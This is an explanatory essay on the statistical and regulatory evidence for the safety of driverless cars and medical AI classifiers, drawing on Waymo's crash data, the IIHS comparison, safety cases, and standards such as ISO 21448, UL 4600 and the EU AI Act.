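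Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. At the time, Google's self-driving project, later Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo has since driven more than 200 times that distance with nobody at the wheel, but it did so by carrying passengers through ordinary traffic, which exposed the public to the risk before the evidence existed.

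The calculation also assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues called this unrealistic, because nobody would build such a vehicle without taking many precautions first. It would be better to ask how much a clean record adds to the confidence engineers already have.

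Suppose a new car's death rate is either a tenth of the human rate or twice the human rate. The safe version would have about a 90% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death, and the dangerous version about an 11% chance. If engineers had good grounds to think there was only a 10% chance that the car was the dangerous version, they could lower that to 1.4% after a record with no deaths. If they had started at 50%, the same record would lower it to 11%. The researcher similarly concludes that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand, and that strong claims remain hard to prove.

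### The driverless record

Waymo publishes the largest record. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from its published reductions:

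| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Anyone injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| A pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |

Differences this large are unlikely to be due to luck. The fleet had three serious crashes in 271 million miles. At 95% confidence, the true rate is at most 7.75 such crashes over that distance, less than a seventh of the human figure. The fleet has also passed the 161 million miles that Kalra and Paddock thought necessary to show even a 20% improvement in injuries.

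Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance that the rule of three requires for a fleet with no deaths, but its most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries. The US average rate would produce about three deaths in 271 million miles. With so few deaths expected, a different count is weak evidence unless it is zero.

The result depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. Waymo uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The weighting matters a great deal because the human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also raises the human injury figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments,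 which probably makes those two comparisons slightly unfavorable to its cars.

Some differences remain. The data don't allow Waymo to adjust for time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo has compared its cars with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

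The improvement is smallest for front-to-rear crashes between vehicles. Waymo cars were in 88 injury crashes of this kind, 48% fewer than the expected 169, while injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the expected number. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of the injury crashes that involve Waymo cars. Some could happen because the car braked hard for a false alarm, and others because an inattentive driver hit a car that had stopped sensibly, but the published totals don't separate the two.

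The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read reports of 736 crashes on public roads involving several companies' automated cars, and judged that a typical driver would have reported 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the crashes in that 22%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure.

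Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures can both be right, because Waymo's covers only injury crashes and includes more recent driving.

IIHS concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. The study counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but without mileage, nobody outside those companies can turn the counts into rates. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's data come only from city roads that the company mapped in advance.

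All these figures describe whole vehicles, with their lidar, radar, maps, planning software and remote assistants. They are good evidence that a car can be safe despite its classifier's mistakes, which is the argument for relying on safeguards outside the classifier. They don't measure how often the classifier mislabels unfamiliar objects, because a mistake that another part of the car corrects doesn't cause a crash.

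### Rare events and good averages

Critics reply that the events that worry them most are rare, so they take the longest to appear in a crash record. A fleet meets a red light every few minutes, so a fault in handling red lights will soon be obvious. A fault that matters on average once in a billion miles has a 76% chance of staying hidden for 271 million miles. Rivers reports that Waymo recalled its whole fleet at the end of November 2026 because some cars had entered closed freeway lanes and others had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Neither situation is exotic, yet the recall came after more than 271 million driverless miles.

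This reply is weaker than it looks. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange event, each occurring on average once in a billion miles. In 271 million miles, a fleet will encounter about 271 strange events, though about three-quarters of the kinds will not have occurred. If the cars handled such events badly, crashes from the 271 would already be in the record. A good record therefore limits how much total harm we can expect from rare events, including kinds that have not happened yet, even though we can't tell from it what those kinds are.

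That limit holds only while the mix of events stays the same. If Waymo moves to snowy cities, its cars will meet events that are rare in the record. New software can introduce faults, so miles driven with earlier versions are weaker evidence of its safety. The calculation also assumes that events affect one car at a time. A blackout or a shared software fault can affect hundreds at once, and years of good averages would not have revealed that risk.

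Supporters of driverless cars answer that people misperceive things too. Kalra and Paddock cite a federal estimate that human error, such as misjudging what another driver will do, causes more than 90% of crashes. Alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%, though these factors can overlap and don't necessarily cause the crash.

This is a good answer if the goal is to minimize total injuries. A driver who doesn't see the mattress because he is texting hits it just as hard as a car that mislabels it. But people mostly make these errors because they are distracted, not because the object is unfamiliar. An alert driver who has never seen a mattress on a freeway still knows at once that it is solid and in the way. Replacing human drivers could therefore prevent many injuries while causing a few that an attentive driver would have avoided. Someone who wants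 the fewest injuries should accept that trade-off, but others may think a company owes the public at least the care of an attentive driver.

Hospitals face the same statistical problem on a smaller scale. In Sweden's MASAI trial, about 53,000 women had their mammograms read with AI support. If researchers had looked for a particular kind of harm from unfamiliar images and found no cases, the rule of three would put its rate below about 1 in 18,000. A programme that screens a million women could still have up to about 57 cases.

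### Arguing from parts

Engineers in many industries therefore write a safety case without waiting for a crash record. Hodge and colleagues define a safety case as documented evidence together with a structured chain of arguments. The engineers start with the ways the whole system could cause harm and work out how each part could contribute. Each part, such as the pedestrian detector, then gets its own safety requirements, and independent testers use data kept separate from the training set to check whether it meets them.

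The main advantage is that testing the parts takes much less time than testing the whole. Suppose a company wants to show that its cars will seriously injure someone by hitting an unfamiliar object less than once in 100 million miles. It could break the claim down as follows:

1. Fleet logs show that a car meets an unfamiliar solid object in its lane no more than once in 10,000 miles.
2. The lidar and brakes fail to prevent a collision with no more than 1 in 1,000 such objects.
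3. No more than 1 in 10 of those collisions causes a serious injury.

Multiplying the three figures gives one serious injury in 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the company would need to drive 300 million miles without a serious injury to show this on the road. But it could test the claim about lidar and brakes with 3,000 runs on a track, if none ended in a collision.

This saving depends on more assumptions. The objects on the track must be as difficult as those on the road, and the company must think of every important hazard. If the fleet logs rely on the same detector that misses unfamiliar objects, the estimate in the first step will be too low. The National Academies acknowledge that safety cases work when a system operates in surroundings like those its designers considered, but the designers may not have considered an unfamiliar input.

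Hodge and colleagues see two uses for detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Before release, developers can make good detection a condition for accepting the software. After release, the detector can log inputs that break the safety case's assumptions. If it logged unfamiliar objects once every 1,000 miles instead of the assumed 10,000, the company would know that its estimate of injuries was ten times too low. The safety case must also specify who responds to such an alert and how. But a detector can't log the objects it misses, so the company also needs another source, such as people reviewing random samples of video.

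Safety cases and crash records can support each other. Waymo uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready and describes its crash data as a retrospective check. Waymo (2026) says the cars also undergo a formal safety review before they drive on public roads. In the mailing-list researcher's terms, a sound safety case justifies the initial confidence, and safe driving then adds to it. A poor safety case written by a company eager to launch can give false confidence, and this risk is a good reason for outsiders to examine safety cases.

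### What the rules require

Older safety standards mainly cover faults. Under ISO 26262, the general standard for vehicle electronics, engineers look for parts that break or software that departs from its specification. A network that labels a mattress "stop" has neither fault, because it has correctly calculated the output its weights imply.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, fills this gap for road vehicles. According to the National Academies, it covers foreseeable misuse and systems that work as intended but meet situations beyond their abilities. It classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers have to reduce the hazardous ones, known and unknown, until the remaining risk is acceptable. A mattress in the road, for example, is an unknown hazard until someone encounters one or thinks to test for it.

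ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, applies the same approach to AI in vehicles. Developers set safety requirements for the AI component and its training data, argue that the component meets them, and keep monitoring it after release. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around the safety case and does not set a pass mark for safety. Companies have to track indicators that would reveal a false assumption in the safety case, and update it when something unexpected happens on the road.

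The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to asking that systems refuse unfamiliar inputs. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, it tells applicants to design systems that monitor whether their inputs stay within the range and distribution for which the applicant has shown good performance, and that alert the user when inputs fall outside it. The guidance covers systems that assist or work alongside people, not fully autonomous aircraft.

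The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices recommends that manufacturers show that their data represent the intended patients, describe the device's known limitations, and plan how to monitor its performance as patients and equipment change. The guidance clearly covers a change of scanner, but it doesn't require a device to be able to refuse an unfamiliar image.

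The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings. Measures to achieve this can include backups and fail-safe plans. People overseeing such a system must be able to notice anomalies, resist automation bias and stop the system. As adopted, the Act treats many diagnostic networks as high-risk, but it leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own approval laws.

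None of these documents specifies what share of unfamiliar inputs a system must detect. A single figure would mean little, since the same network can accept 1% of the unfamiliar images in one test and 65% in another. But without a required figure, a company has considerable freedom to choose its own tests. Jonathan How, an MIT engineer on the National Academies committee, told the Academies that guidance for machine learning in safety-critical settings has improved a lot but is still inadequate. He wants companies to report near misses as well as accidents.

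### Evidence that could change minds

Near misses would be especially useful evidence, because a fleet has far more of them than crashes. If companies published every case in which a car came close to an object it had mislabelled, outsiders could see how often the cars needed their other safeguards. A low crash rate would suggest good perception if such cases were rare. If they were common, it would suggest that the cars rely heavily on those safeguards, and that a hazard the safeguards also failed to handle could be serious.

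A staged test could measure more directly how the car handles unfamiliar objects. An independent team would choose 300 objects that the developers had not seen, place each one on a closed road, and send the car towards it in varied light and weather. If the car avoided all 300, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 1% for objects and conditions like those in the test. The team should also test attentive human drivers in the same way. Comparing the failure rates would show whether the car handles strange objects worse than people do, which the crash record can't show.

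Cummings, who asks only that cars drive slightly better than the average human, already has much of the evidence she wants for slow city streets. Similar results on freeways and in snow, from more than one company, would weaken her wider case. A critic who thinks no classifier should be used unless it can detect unfamiliar inputs will need more than a crash record, which measures how safely the whole car drives and not whether the network has that ability. Good results from a detector that the developers had finalised before anyone chose the unfamiliar test objects would address that objection directly.

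Supporters should change their minds if serious crashes begin to cluster around objects that an attentive driver would have avoided, or if crash rates rise towards the human level each time a fleet enters a new city. The strongest evidence against relying on deferring to humans would come from the cases that software clears without a radiologist reading them. A hospital could have radiologists check a random sample of these cases for any disease, including diseases outside the network's labels. If they found no missed disease in 3,000 cases, the rate of missed disease would be below 1 in 1,000, provided the radiologists could see it themselves.
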